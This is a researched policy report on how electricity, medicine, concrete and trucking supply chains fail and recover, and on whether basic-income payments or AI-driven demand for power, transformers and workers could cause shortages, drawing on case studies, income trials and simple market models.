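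Subways and filling stations shut down during the blackout, and most mobile networks couldn't carry calls, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The blackout stranded 116 trains, but most Spanish airports kept running on backup power, according to NPR's *Spain and Portugal begin recovering from a massive blackout* (2025). Hospitals in Madrid and Catalonia used generators for critical patients and suspended routine work, according to Power Technology.

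During the blackout in Spain, a data center with 12 hours of backup fuel would have shut down before the grid was fully restored, while one with 48 hours would have kept running. Eight operators kept their data centers running, but *SPARC* reports that traffic at four major internet exchanges fell by 33 to 70%, probably because so many people and firms had no power.

The blackout probably killed more people than the eight in the official count. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used death records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without it. They estimate 167 extra deaths in Spain by the end of the second day after the blackout, with a range of 28 to 300. More than half were women aged 85 or over. They found no clear increase in Portugal. Over the full week, the Spanish estimate falls to 72,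 with a range that includes zero. One possible reason for the drop is that some of those who died were so frail they would have died within days anyway.

### Texas, February 2021

The Texas outages started more slowly and lasted longer. A severe cold spell froze equipment at power stations and gas wells. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was unavailable, nearly half the state grid's record winter demand, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by staff of the federal energy regulator, FERC. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered the first power cuts soon after 1 a.m. on February 15, and within about an hour they exceeded 10,000 megawatts.

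The power cuts eventually reached 20,000 megawatts in Texas and 23,418 across the wider region, the most that US grid operators had ever ordered. They left over 4.5 million Texans without electricity, some for up to four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. ERCOT ordered the cuts to protect the rest of the grid, which ERCOT said came within five minutes of a total collapse. Restarting the grid after a collapse could have taken weeks.

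The gas and electricity shortages made each other worse. Some of the power cuts hit gas wells and compressors, which left power stations with even less fuel. Texas also runs its own grid, with few links to its neighbors, so it could import little electricity.

The state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. Water systems failed, and more than 14 million Texans had to boil their tap water. Many of the Gulf Coast chemical plants that make most of the country's plastics also shut down. Some took weeks to restart, and manufacturers were short of plastics for months after power returned.

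A government could not wait for trouble with the electricity supply before reacting. It would have to watch for earlier signs, such as missed maintenance at power plants or too few staff in control rooms.

### The flooded IV plant

Hurricane Helene flooded Baxter's North Cove plant in Marion, North Carolina, in late September 2024. The plant made about 60% of the intravenous (IV) fluids used in the United States, mostly bags of sterile salt or sugar water that hospitals use to hydrate patients and dilute other drugs. Another 25% came from a B. Braun plant in Daytona Beach, Florida (Mundell, 2024, *U.S. Scrambles to Find Hospital IV Fluids After Helene Damages NC Plant*). Less than two weeks later, Hurricane Milton threatened the Daytona Beach plant, which escaped serious damage.

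Baxter began rationing within days, limiting hospitals to 60% of their usual orders from October 9, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Baxter International releases first IV solutions manufactured at hurricane-hit NC facility*. Some hospitals paused surgery, and the country imported IV bags from Europe and China. The Chinese bags had different labels and instructions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IV fluid shortage expected to ease by December*. In November, 86% of healthcare providers reported shortages, according to Medical Device Network (2025).

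The plant recovered faster than Baxter had first expected. It restarted its busiest line, which made about a quarter of its output, on October 31. Three weeks later it had about half its capacity back and released its first new one-liter bags. By December 19, eight of the ten lines were running and capacity was at about 85%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Baxter restarts 8 of 10 manufacturing lines* (2024). Baxter (2024) expected full output early in 2025.

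Baxter began filling orders for two of its saline products in full on January 22, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the national saline shortage over on August 8, 2025, according to AHA's *Baxter restarts busiest IV solutions manufacturing line*. The plant needed a little over three months, but the official shortage lasted more than ten. The harm to patients is still largely unmeasured. Hospitals can count postponed operations, but it is much harder to tell which patients did worse because they received less fluid.

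### The cisplatin shortage

The 2023 shortage of cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, began with an inspection rather than a disaster. In November 2022, FDA inspectors visited an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in western India and found a clumsy attempt to hide quality problems, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care. Intas stopped production at the plant, which had supplied about half of the cisplatin used in the United States.

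The FDA announced a shortage on February 10, 2023, two to three months after the inspection. Many doctors switched to carboplatin, a related drug that Intas also made, and it ran short too. By May, 70% of the cancer centers in one survey lacked enough cisplatin, according to Healio's *Study reveals ‘multifaceted consequences’ of cisplatin shortage* (2024). In a survey that summer, 57% of hospital pharmacists called their chemotherapy shortages critical, meaning that they were rationing, delaying or canceling treatment. ASHP's *More than half of hospital and health-system pharmacists have rationed* describes the results. (ASHP is the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists.)

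Patients lost less treatment than this suggests. Researchers at Penn Medicine studied people with advanced cancers and found that use of platinum chemotherapy, the family that includes both drugs, fell by only 2.7% over the year from February 2023. At the worst point, in June, it was down 15.1%. They estimate that about 1,000 patients across the country went without these drugs. After a median follow-up of 7.6 months, patients had died at the same rate as the year before, probably because doctors had other effective drugs.

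But the study covered advanced cancers, and doctors also use cisplatin to try to cure people whose cancer hasn't spread far. At 26 practices that treat head and neck cancer, cisplatin use fell 15% during the shortage, according to Healio. A lower cure rate could take years to show, as Jacob Reibel, an oncologist who worked on the mortality research, also says in *Why There's a Shortage of Chemotherapy Drugs* (Greenwood, *Time*, 2026).

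The FDA took cisplatin off its shortage list in June 2024, after 16 months, but some American cancer centers were still short of cisplatin and carboplatin in September 2026, according to *Cancer Drug Shortages Persist Into Fourth Year, NCCN Data Show* (Caffrey, 2026). One new cause is the war in Iran, which has made it hard for some of the few manufacturers to get ingredients, according to Greenwood. Hospitals in India ran short of both drugs in June, according to Business Today (2026).

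### Why cheap medicines have few makers

Cisplatin's patent expired long ago, so any company that meets the FDA's standards can make it, but few want to. According to Greenwood, American hospitals and the groups that buy for them look for the lowest price and usually don't promise to buy a particular amount. The winning company has to maintain an expensive sterile line without knowing how much it will sell, and it can often use the same line for a drug that pays better. An industry representative said in 2023, in an article carried by POZ, that generic drug makers were losing money on about half their products.

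Low prices also help explain why wholesalers hold only about a month's supply of most drugs and hospitals hold less. A manufacturer that kept six months of cisplatin in stock would tie up money and risk throwing out expired vials. Hospitals would benefit from that reserve, but they rarely pay more for it, and they can't easily tell which manufacturers have a backup production line.

In most markets a shortage would push up the price and attract new producers, but drug prices in the United States respond slowly because contracts fix many of them. Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, pays for many injected drugs according to average prices from two quarters earlier. Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, charges manufacturers a penalty when they raise prices faster than inflation. So a hospital may face a shortage in the strict sense, where it is willing to pay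 the going price or more and is still unable to get the drug.

Rivals also need the FDA to approve their version of a drug, including the factory that makes it and the source of its active ingredient. Changing or expanding a sterile line needs approval too. A company spends months making test batches and checking that they don't degrade in storage before it applies to sell a new generic, and the FDA then aims to decide on a standard application within ten months. Existing producers can move faster, but Fresenius Kabi and Pfizer raised their carboplatin output in the spring of 2023 and still couldn't make up the shortfall.

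The Intas inspection shows why the rules are needed, since a contaminated injection can kill. Regulators can relax the rules in an emergency. The FDA allowed Chinese-made cisplatin into the United States on June 2, 2023, 16 weeks after it announced the shortage. Imported IV fluids were arriving within about five weeks of the North Carolina flood.

Several brands of a drug may depend on the same source. Greenwood cites an estimate that 41% of the starting chemicals for medicines come only from China. RAPS (2026), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that 33 of 75 drugs in shortage in the United States at the end of 2025 needed at least one starting chemical made in only one country.

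### How many medicines are short now

ASHP counted 227 active drug shortages in the United States in the second quarter of 2026. The total had risen for three quarters in a row but was still well below the record of 323 in early 2024 (AJMC, 2026). Cancer drug shortages got worse in the third quarter because of disruptions at Pfizer and higher demand, according to Jeffries's *Cancer drug shortages worsen* (2026). Nearly half of the new shortages in 2026 involve a drug with only one manufacturer, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *6 new drugs in shortage* (2026).

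The FDA listed 76 drugs in May, about a third of ASHP's figure. The FDA counts a shortage when national supply doesn't meet national demand, while ASHP also counts supply problems that force pharmacists to change how they prepare or dispense a drug. A hospital can therefore have trouble getting a drug that the FDA does not list.

Many reported drug supply problems never reduce use by much. *Drug Supply Shortages* (Lyons, 2026) describes a study of disruption reports from 2017 to 2021. Purchases fell by at least a third within six months after 13.7% of the reports, compared with 4.1% for similar drugs with no report. Early in the Covid pandemic, the figure for drugs with reports rose to 34.2%. The one-third threshold is high enough that it would have missed the 15% fall in platinum chemotherapy at the peak of the 2023 shortage.

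The average US drug shortage on the list at the end of 2025 had lasted 5.3 years, up from about two years in 2019, according to CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*. This doesn't mean a new shortage will typically last five years, because short ones leave the list quickly and long ones make up most of it on any given day. Still, 64% of the drugs on the list had been short for more than three years, which a temporary factory accident can't explain. The cause is probably low prices.

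### Concrete

Evidence on cement shortages since 2021 is limited because nobody tracks them continuously, as is done for medicines, and most accounts come from builders who waited longer than usual. British builders had trouble getting bagged cement in 2021, when demand surged after the first pandemic lockdowns. Some American suppliers rationed cement in 2022. US imports rose from roughly 20 million tonnes in 2021 to roughly 25 million in 2022, which suggests that the country lacked enough domestic capacity but could buy the difference abroad.

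Seattle's concrete shortage is a clearer case, although the cause was a lack of drivers. More than 300 workers, mostly concrete mixer drivers, went on strike in stages from late 2021 and stayed out for more than four months. The region had cement, gravel and working plants throughout, but nobody can stockpile wet concrete, so each company's deliveries stopped when its drivers went on strike. Light-rail construction slowed, and contractors sent workers home.

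This case is the closest to claim B, because production stopped when people stopped working. But strikers leave together and intend to return once they have a better contract. People who quit because they receive a transfer would leave one at a time, giving employers a chance to raise pay or train replacements.

Daily life in Seattle carried on because people use the concrete already in place. The United States has roughly 147 million homes and finishes about 1.5 million a year. If builders finished none for a year, the country would have only about 1% fewer homes than otherwise. Rents would rise somewhat, but nearly everyone would still have a home.

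Some repairs can't wait long, because the damaged structure is already out of use. Seattle closed the West Seattle Bridge in 2020 after engineers found growing cracks, and the strike later delayed its repair, which needed only a small amount of concrete. Oil and gas producers can't wait long either. They use cement to seal each new well, and output from shale wells falls so quickly that companies have to keep drilling. These uses take a small part of the total, so a city or national government could reserve cement for them. The US industry had 27 days' supply in storage at the end of 2025, which would last much longer if ordinary building stopped.

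| Chain and case | Time to failure | Buffer stock | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 24 seconds | Very little on the grid; 12 or 48 hours of fuel at a data center | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |
| Electricity, Texas, 2021 | About an hour from the first cuts to more than 10,000 megawatts | Very little on the grid | Up to four days |
| IV fluids, United States, 2024 | Days until rationing began | About a month at wholesalers for a typical drug, less at hospitals | A little over three months for the plant, more than ten for the official shortage |
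| Cisplatin, United States, 2023 | Two to three months from the inspection | About a month at wholesalers for a typical drug, less at hospitals | 16 months on the FDA's list, with some centers still short in 2026 |
| Concrete, Seattle, 2021–22 | As soon as a company's drivers stopped | None for wet concrete; about 27 days of cement nationally in 2025 | More than four months |

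## How many people keep these supply chains running, and would cash transfers draw them away?

About 300 people stopped most of Seattle's concrete supply in 2021 and 2022, while the kilns that made the cement kept running. Claim B requires resignations to have a similar effect. Whether they could depends on how many people each supply chain employs and how many of them would quit if they received cash.

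### Few people in the plants, many on the roads

US government statistics give a rough count. The figures below are rounded and date from the mid-2020s, and the last column is simple division.

| Work (United States) | Workers | Output in a year | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia plants | 1,600 | 14 million tonnes of nitrogen | 9,000 tonnes |
| Cement plants and their quarries | 13,000 | 84 million tonnes | 6,500 tonnes |
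| Oil refineries | 65,000 | 6 billion barrels of crude | 90,000 barrels |
| Power stations and grids | 400,000 | 4,400 terawatt-hours | 11 gigawatt-hours |
| Drug manufacturing | 350,000 | No useful single measure | – |
| Heavy truck driving | 2.1 million | 10 billion tonnes of freight | 5,000 tonnes |

At 14 kilograms of nitrogen per person, one worker at an ammonia plant makes enough for more than 600,000 people. The 1,600 workers are only those who make ammonia. Turning it into urea, mining phosphate and blending the finished products takes more people, but the whole US fertilizer and pesticide industry employs fewer than 50,000. Cement plants also have small workforces, averaging about 130 people across the 97 plants Hatfield counts.

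Ammonia plants and kilns need few people because material flows through them continuously. A plant that makes 3,000 tonnes of ammonia a day has roughly as many compressors, reactors and control valves as one that makes 1,000. The equipment is bigger, but an operator can watch a big compressor as easily as a small one. Owners therefore build large plants, which need barely more staff than small ones.

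The plant runs day and night, so each post has to be covered for 168 hours a week. That takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays, sickness and training. A plant with 12 posts on each shift therefore needs about 60 operators. Each operator qualifies for particular posts, so one who knows the hydrogen section may not be able to run the ammonia section. Operators have little to do on a quiet night, but they are needed most when a compressor trips or the plant has to restart, because a mistake then can wreck equipment or kill someone.

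Making medicines takes many more people per tonne. Factories make them in batches, often several products on the same line, and between batches staff have to clean the equipment, take samples and fill in records.

Every truck needs a driver, so as the economy grows and moves more goods, it needs more drivers. A concrete mixer carries about 8 cubic meters, which contain some 2.5 tonnes of cement. One cement worker makes 6,500 tonnes a year, enough for about 2,600 loads. At four loads a day for 250 days a year, a driver delivers 1,000, so it takes two or three drivers to deliver the concrete made with one worker's cement. More drivers bring the sand and gravel, and construction crews, part of an American industry that employs over 8 million people, place the concrete.

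Maintenance is also labor-intensive, but the table mostly leaves it out because plants hire contractors for much of it. Every few years, an ammonia plant or refinery shuts down for several weeks while hundreds of welders, pipefitters and electricians, sometimes more than a thousand, open it up and repair it. Owners can postpone this work, so a shortage of fitters would take longer to cause trouble than a shortage of drivers, and would be harder to notice.

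### What machines do in late 2026

Machines already do most of the minute-to-minute control. Computers have adjusted the valves in chemical plants since the 1970s, while operators supervise on screens. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system run a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point, for 35 days without a person stepping in. Industrial gas companies run many of their smaller plants from a distant control center, with nobody on site at night. Power companies run wind farms and many hydroelectric stations the same way.

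But people still have to walk the plant listening for bad bearings, isolate pumps before anyone opens them, replace spent catalyst and fix leaks. These jobs differ each time and take place in cramped spaces, and the robots in Playground's test are a long way from doing them. Data center builders also want to hire the electricians these plants need.

Driverless trucks are further along than robots, but there are few of them. Mining companies have used them in quarries and open pits for well over a decade, and Kodiak, an American developer, runs them on private roads in the Texas oilfields. Aurora had 25 trucks operating on public highways in late July and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Its newest trucks run between cities in Texas and Arizona and need nobody in the cab. If a tire bursts,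 the truck pulls over and Aurora sends a person to fix it, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026).

Other companies still keep someone on board. Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in its cabs in 2025, two weeks after Aurora started driverless runs. Paccar's chief executive said in July 2026 that he didn't plan to remove drivers yet. Volvo plans to begin driverless operation in early 2027. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026) reports that in October Volvo trucks with software from Waabi began hauling freight straight to other companies' sites in Texas, whereas earlier services had mostly run between the developers' own terminals.

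Kodiak AI aimed to remove the observer from its Dallas–Houston trucks by the end of 2026 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). On December 1 it was still nearing its first driverless highway run (Fisher, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*, 2026). California issued its first permits to test self-driving trucks only in August, days after the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

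US law limits a truck driver to 11 hours of driving a day. A driverless truck can run far longer, so 200 of them might do the work of 500 people, or about one in 4,000 of the country's heavy truck drivers. The highway routes are also the easiest part of the job. A tanker driver connects hoses and pumps fuel into underground tanks, and a mixer driver swings the chute into place while the concrete pours. Claim B is right that these chains need people, and in late 2026 the drivers and fitters are the hardest to do without.

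### What happens when drivers stop

On September 7, 2000, British farmers and truck owners protesting fuel taxes began blockading the Stanlow oil refinery in northwest England. The protest spread to most of the country's refineries and depots. Only a few thousand people took part, but tanker drivers would not or could not drive past them. By September 12, about 3,000 filling stations had closed, and within a week most of the country's stations had run out, although the refineries were still full of fuel. Hospitals canceled operations, and some supermarkets rationed bread and milk. The protesters went home on September 14 and gave the government 60 days to act. In November, it froze fuel duty and announced some cuts.

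Brazil's truckers began a strike over the price of diesel on May 21, 2018, and many blocked the highways, so drivers who wanted to work couldn't. Trucks carry over 60% of the country's cargo, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Filling stations in São Paulo state began to run out of fuel after about 72 hours, AL DÍA News reported. Ten airports also ran out, and livestock starved on farms that couldn't get feed.

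Industrial output fell 10.9% from April to May, according to IEDI (2018), a Brazilian institute that studies industry. The strike covered 11 of May's 31 days, so if the whole loss came on those days, factories produced about 30% less than normal during the strike. They lost their raw materials and their deliveries at the same time, according to a manager at Brazil's statistics office (IBGE, 2018). Output of durable goods such as cars fell 27.4%. Pará, a mining state that sends its ore out by rail, was the only one of 15 areas where output grew.

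Supermarkets fared better than factories. Sales of food, drink and tobacco rose 0.6% that month, which IEDI attributes partly to stocks. Some shops ran out of fresh food, but an average household could eat for 11 days from shop shelves and its own cupboards. That food would not have lasted through a month-long strike.

The Brazilian truckers' strike ended because the government gave in to the drivers. It cut the tax on diesel for 60 days, promised to change prices monthly instead of daily and set a minimum price for freight (Seton Hall University, 2018). The head of the state oil company Petrobras also left (Bloomberg, *How Brazil's Economic Recovery Got Run Off the Road*, 2018). Industrial output rose 13.1% in June, to slightly above its April level (IBGE, *Industrial production up 13.1% in June*, 2018), and 15 of 26 industries made up their whole loss within the month (IEDI). The central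 bank's index of all economic activity fell 3.35% and then rose 3.42% (MercoPress, 2018). Output could recover quickly because the factories were intact and the drivers came back.

A strike by even fewer drivers can cause a fuel shortage. In April 2019 a Portuguese union of tanker drivers, with under 1,000 members, went on strike. A day later Lisbon's airport was short of fuel, and the government declared an energy crisis. The union called off the strike on its fourth day.

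The British driver shortage of 2021 is a better model for resignations than these strikes and blockades, because drivers left one by one. According to the Office for National Statistics, Britain had about 268,000 heavy truck drivers in the year to June 2021, 39,000 (13%) fewer than two years earlier. Older drivers had retired, and many European Union drivers had gone home after Brexit and during the pandemic. Few new drivers replaced them because the lockdowns had canceled tens of thousands of driving tests.

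For most of that time the effects were small, such as late deliveries, gaps on shelves, and milk that dairies had to pour away. Then on September 23 news leaked that BP was short of tanker drivers and might have to ration deliveries. BP had closed only a handful of stations, but motorists rushed to fill their tanks, and three days later about two-thirds of the independent filling stations in one trade association had sold out. Soldiers began driving tankers on October 4, and most areas were back to normal by mid-October.

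The driver shortage took longer to end. Companies raised pay and offered signing bonuses, and the government added driving tests and relaxed the limits on working hours. It also offered temporary visas, but few foreign drivers wanted them. Britain had lost 13% of its drivers in two years, which left its delivery system so fragile that a rumor could disrupt it, though freight kept moving and the pumps were dry for only a couple of weeks. The government had months to act and let most of them pass.

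### Trials that paid some people

The best evidence on whether a transfer would take 13% of drivers off the road comes from a trial that the American nonprofit OpenResearch organized. Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund the trial (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026). He is one of the Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who expect AI to make a basic income necessary.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago, with household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line. Of these, 1,000 people chosen by lottery received $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023, with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, mainly to keep them answering surveys. The average household had earned about $29,900 in 2019, so the $1,000 payment raised its income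 by 40%. More than 95% of participants were still answering the main surveys at the end, which is very rare.

The cash reduced the share of people with a job by 4.1 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1 point to about 7. Surveys alone showed a fall of 2.3 points and state payroll records, which miss some casual work, showed 6.6, so the estimate combines the two. The paper's first version, in July 2024, put the fall at 2 points, and many articles still quote that number. Participants worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Not counting the transfer, participants each earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, or 5 to 6% less.

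Most of this came from people leaving their main job or taking longer to find another, and little came from people dropping a second job. The average spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the comparison group and 0.8 months longer in the group that received the cash. The researchers suggest that many low-paid jobs don't let people cut their hours. An operator in a fertilizer plant on a fixed rota of 12-hour shifts can't easily work 5% less either, and may have to choose between the full job and none.

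The effect also grew during the trial, which might mean that people were drifting away from work. It shrank in the last months, when participants began looking for jobs because they knew the money was about to stop.

Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, averaged results across American pilots and concluded, by contrast, that they were consistent with no appreciable effect on work. But most of those pilots paid much less than Vivalt and colleagues' trial or ended much sooner. One in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for under a year, and another paid new mothers $333 a month. Many were also too small to detect a 4-point change. Vivalt and colleagues' trial had more people, more money and better records, so it deserves more weight than the average.

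The German pilot paid more relative to what people needed. From June 2021 to May 2024 the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people 1,200 euros a month (Mein Grundeinkommen (2024)), which a frugal single person could live on in much of Germany. Recipients were aged 21 to 40 and had net incomes of 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month (Frankfurt School (2025)). Researchers compared 107 of them with 1,580 people who got nothing (Sinar Daily's *Universal basic income does not stop people working* (2025)).

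Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Basic Income and Labor Supply* that a basic income did not change the share of people with a job. A few recipients seem to have moved to part-time work, though too few to distinguish from chance, and slightly more took up training or education. Bernhard and colleagues also argue that theory doesn't settle whether cash draws people away from work. Cash can let people hold out for a better job, which lengthens the search but may lead to a job they keep for longer. It can also push employers to improve pay or conditions.

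This is encouraging, but 107 people is a small group. If about 85% of them would normally have had a job, a simple comparison could be off by 7 points in either direction by chance, so the German result is compatible with the American one. People in both studies also knew the money would last three years, and few would give up a career for three years of payments.

Between 1968 and 1982 the US federal government ran larger trials of a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum income and reduces the payment as the family earns more. The four experiments were in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; and Seattle and Denver. The Seattle and Denver experiment was the largest, with nearly 5,000 families. The economist Philip Robins pooled the results in 1985 and found that husbands worked about two fewer weeks a year, wives and single mothers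 about three fewer, and teenagers about four fewer.

Two weeks is roughly 4% of a working year, and a UBI of the same size would discourage work less. Some families also underreported their earnings to get larger payments, which made the fall in work look bigger than it was.

Lottery winners' gains are permanent. Mikhail Golosov, Michael Graber and colleagues studied Americans who won at least $30,000 and estimated that every extra $100 of unearned income reduced a household's earnings by about $50. The equivalent reduction in the OpenResearch trial was $28. Lottery winners and plant operators both tend to have higher incomes than the trial's participants, so the larger reduction among winners gives claim B some support. Within the trial, too, households that started with higher incomes cut their earnings by more.

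### Payments that reached everyone

A trial that gives cash to randomly chosen people in a big city is weak evidence of what would happen if a whole workforce got it. Employers might have to raise wages, customers would have more to spend, and people might find it easier to stop working if their friends did. A few programs paid whole populations.

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a dividend from its oil fund each year since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no change in the share of people with jobs, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people work less but that the extra spending creates jobs in shops and restaurants. Alaskans who run oil wells and fuel depots also get the dividend,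 but it is too small to live on.

Iran came closer in December 2010, when it raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had kept very low, and paid the savings back monthly to almost everyone. At first the payment was worth about 29% of the median household's income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no overall fall in hours or employment, though people in their twenties may have worked a little less. Iran is a large producer of urea and oil, so workers in those industries were among the people paid. However, the payment partly made up for higher fuel and bread prices, and inflation soon reduced its value, so Iranians may not have felt much richer.

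The least favorable result for advocates of basic income comes from Dauphin, a small town in Manitoba, Canada. From 1974 to 1979, any family there with a low enough income could claim a guaranteed minimum income. The sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that labor market participation fell by about 11 percentage points, and that nearly a third of the fall occurred because the whole community was eligible. Their data come from a small survey, and many of those who stopped working were young people or single mothers. In separate work, Calnitsky found signs that Dauphin's employers responded by offering higher wages, as employers short of staff would have to do.

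The trials with large payments covered scattered individuals for a few years, and the payments that went to everyone were too small or too brief to live on. So nobody has observed a whole supply chain whose workers all had a permanent living income. The effect on work could be larger than in the trials because the money would last, or smaller because employers would raise pay. Taxes could also change the effect. Donors paid for the trials in Germany and the United States, but a government would probably have to tax the same operators and drivers to fund a national scheme, which would leave them less for each hour they worked.

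### Did pandemic payments cause the shortages of 2021?

During the Covid pandemic the US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until July 2020, and $300 a week from January to September 2021. It also sent most households three checks totaling up to $3,200 per adult. With the extra $600, most unemployed people got more than their old wage. By 2021 factories, restaurants and trucking firms were complaining that they couldn't hire, and cars, furniture and computer chips were scarce. Many people linked these problems to the payments.

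About half the states ended the extra $300 early, in June and July 2021, which let economists test the connection. Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues used bank records to follow people who had been out of work that spring. By early August, the share receiving benefits was about 35 percentage points lower in the states that ended the money early than in the others, but the share with jobs was only about 4 points higher. Harry Holzer, Glenn Hubbard and Michael Strain used a government household survey and found a larger response. They estimated that ending the extra money everywhere would have lowered the national unemployment rate by about 0.3 points that summer.

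The second estimate would mean roughly half a million people, a noticeable number but far too few to explain the more than 10 million vacancies employers had. Unemployment benefits stopped when people took a job, but a UBI would not, so a UBI of the same size should draw fewer people away from work.

The payments did worsen the shortages in another way, because people spent the money. Restaurants and travel were restricted, so they bought goods, and by the spring of 2021 Americans were buying over 15% more goods than before the pandemic. The port of Los Angeles handled a record number of containers that year, but ships still queued outside it. Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared the United States with other rich countries and estimated that its larger support had added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021.

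That is a different problem from the one in claim B, because more goods than usual were moving and buyers wanted still more. A generous UBI might cause it again if the government funded the payments by creating money instead of raising taxes. The effect would probably be smaller for fertilizer, insulin or diesel than for furniture, because few people buy more insulin when they have more cash. Britain's driver shortage is also poor evidence that payments draw people away from work. The main British scheme paid employers to keep people on the payroll, and retirement, migration and canceled tests explain most of the shortage.

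### What a 2-point fall would do

The OpenResearch results give a rough idea of how many workers a transfer might draw away. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that a 1% rise in household income lowers labor market participation by about 0.19%. If a plant operator's household has $80,000 a year after tax, a payment of $1,000 a month would raise its income by 15%, and about 3% of such workers would leave. If both adults got the money, about 6% would leave. These estimates apply a result from poor households to richer ones.

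About 62 of every 100 American adults have a job or want one. If that number falls by 2 points, to 60, the country loses about 5.5 million workers, or 3.2% of them, which is close to the first estimate. Spread evenly, the loss looks like this:

- **Ammonia plants** lose about 50 of 1,600 workers. A plant with 60 operators loses two, and the other 58 can cover for them by working 41.4 hours a week instead of 40.

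- **Cement plants** lose about 420 of 13,000 workers, or four or five each.

- **Trucking** loses about 68,000 of 2.1 million drivers. The law limits their hours, so the others can make up only part of this, and some freight arrives late or costs more.

In an ordinary month about 2% of American workers quit their jobs, mostly to take another one. Cash transfers would cause a one-time loss of workers equal to an extra month and a half of ordinary quits, and a government could spread that out by phasing in the payments. The loss would inconvenience employers and raise wages, but it would not cause fuel shortages.

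The departures could be concentrated among truck drivers. The 5.5 million people who stop working are more than twice the number of heavy truck drivers in the country, so a small national drop in employment could still cause a severe shortage of drivers. To lose 13% of its drivers, as Britain did, the United States would have to lose about 270,000. That is 5% of the people who leave, which means drivers would have to quit at four times the average rate. Long-haul driving is lonely and keeps people away from home for days, so a rate somewhat above the average is plausible. Four times the average seems high, though none of the trials reported results for drivers.

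Some truck drivers also matter more than others. Americans use about 530 million gallons of gasoline and diesel a day, or about 62,000 tanker loads. If each driver delivers four loads a shift, about 25,000 drivers could deliver all of it, allowing for days off. That is about 1% of heavy truck drivers, but losing a few thousand of these tanker drivers in a month would cause more trouble than losing 50,000 drivers who haul furniture.

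But there are so few of these workers that employers could afford to pay them more to stay. Paying each of those 25,000 drivers an extra $20,000 a year would cost $500 million a year, or about a quarter of a cent per gallon. Paying every cement worker an extra $50,000 would add less than $8 to the cost of a tonne of cement, which sells for about $160 at the plant. Higher wages would not persuade everyone who has enough to live on to keep working, and a new ammonia operator can't be trained in a month. But higher wages could draw drivers from less urgent freight fairly quickly, since many already hold most of the licenses they need.

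Makers of cheap generic drugs have thin margins and prices that change slowly, so they would have more trouble paying higher wages than fuel or cement companies would. If a generous transfer did cause a shortage in the strict sense, it would be more likely to affect sterile injectable drugs than fuel.

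## Does building AI and robots take materials, power and workers from other production?

The AI industry is hiring electricians and buying up power, transformers, memory chips and copper. If it outbid the companies that make essential goods, their output could fall even if no plant broke down and nobody gave up work. A maker of cheap generic drugs, for example, would struggle to match higher wages. In claim B, such companies lose workers because a transfer is large enough to live on.

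### What happens when a big new buyer arrives

Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and every new neighborhood and factory needs them. Suppose the plants that serve a region make 100 a month and sell them to utilities and home builders for $50,000 each. For every $1,000 added to the price, these customers order one fewer. The plants are running near capacity, so it takes an extra $5,000 to get one more transformer out of them.

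Then data center developers start buying 30 transformers a month, whatever the price. Utilities and builders want 150 − P transformers a month and the plants make 90 + 0.2P, where P is the price in thousands of dollars. The market balances when 150 − P + 30 = 90 + 0.2P, which gives a price of $75,000.

| | Price | Transformers made | Data centers get | Utilities and builders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
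| Before | $50,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Data centers arrive, plants nearly full | $75,000 | 105 | 30 | 75 |
| After the plants expand | $56,000 | 124 | 30 | 94 |

Utilities and builders get a quarter fewer transformers, even though the industry's figures would show a boom, with output up 5% and sales up by more than half. As at the farm-supply depot, this is a price rise, and a loss of purchasing power for builders who can't afford the new price, but not a shortage.

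If the plants kept the price at $50,000, there would be a shortage instead, and the waiting list would grow by 30 transformers a month.

The last row assumes that the manufacturers build new production lines and make four more transformers for each extra $1,000. This prevents most of the damage. How much other buyers lose therefore depends on how big the newcomer is and how quickly producers can expand.

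### How big the newcomer is

Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centers and on computers and communications equipment, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). That is about 1.3% of GDP above the earlier trend, and Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. The import share is about 90% for computers but only about 10% for construction. So most of the chips come from abroad, while the buildings, the power and the workers have to come from the United States.

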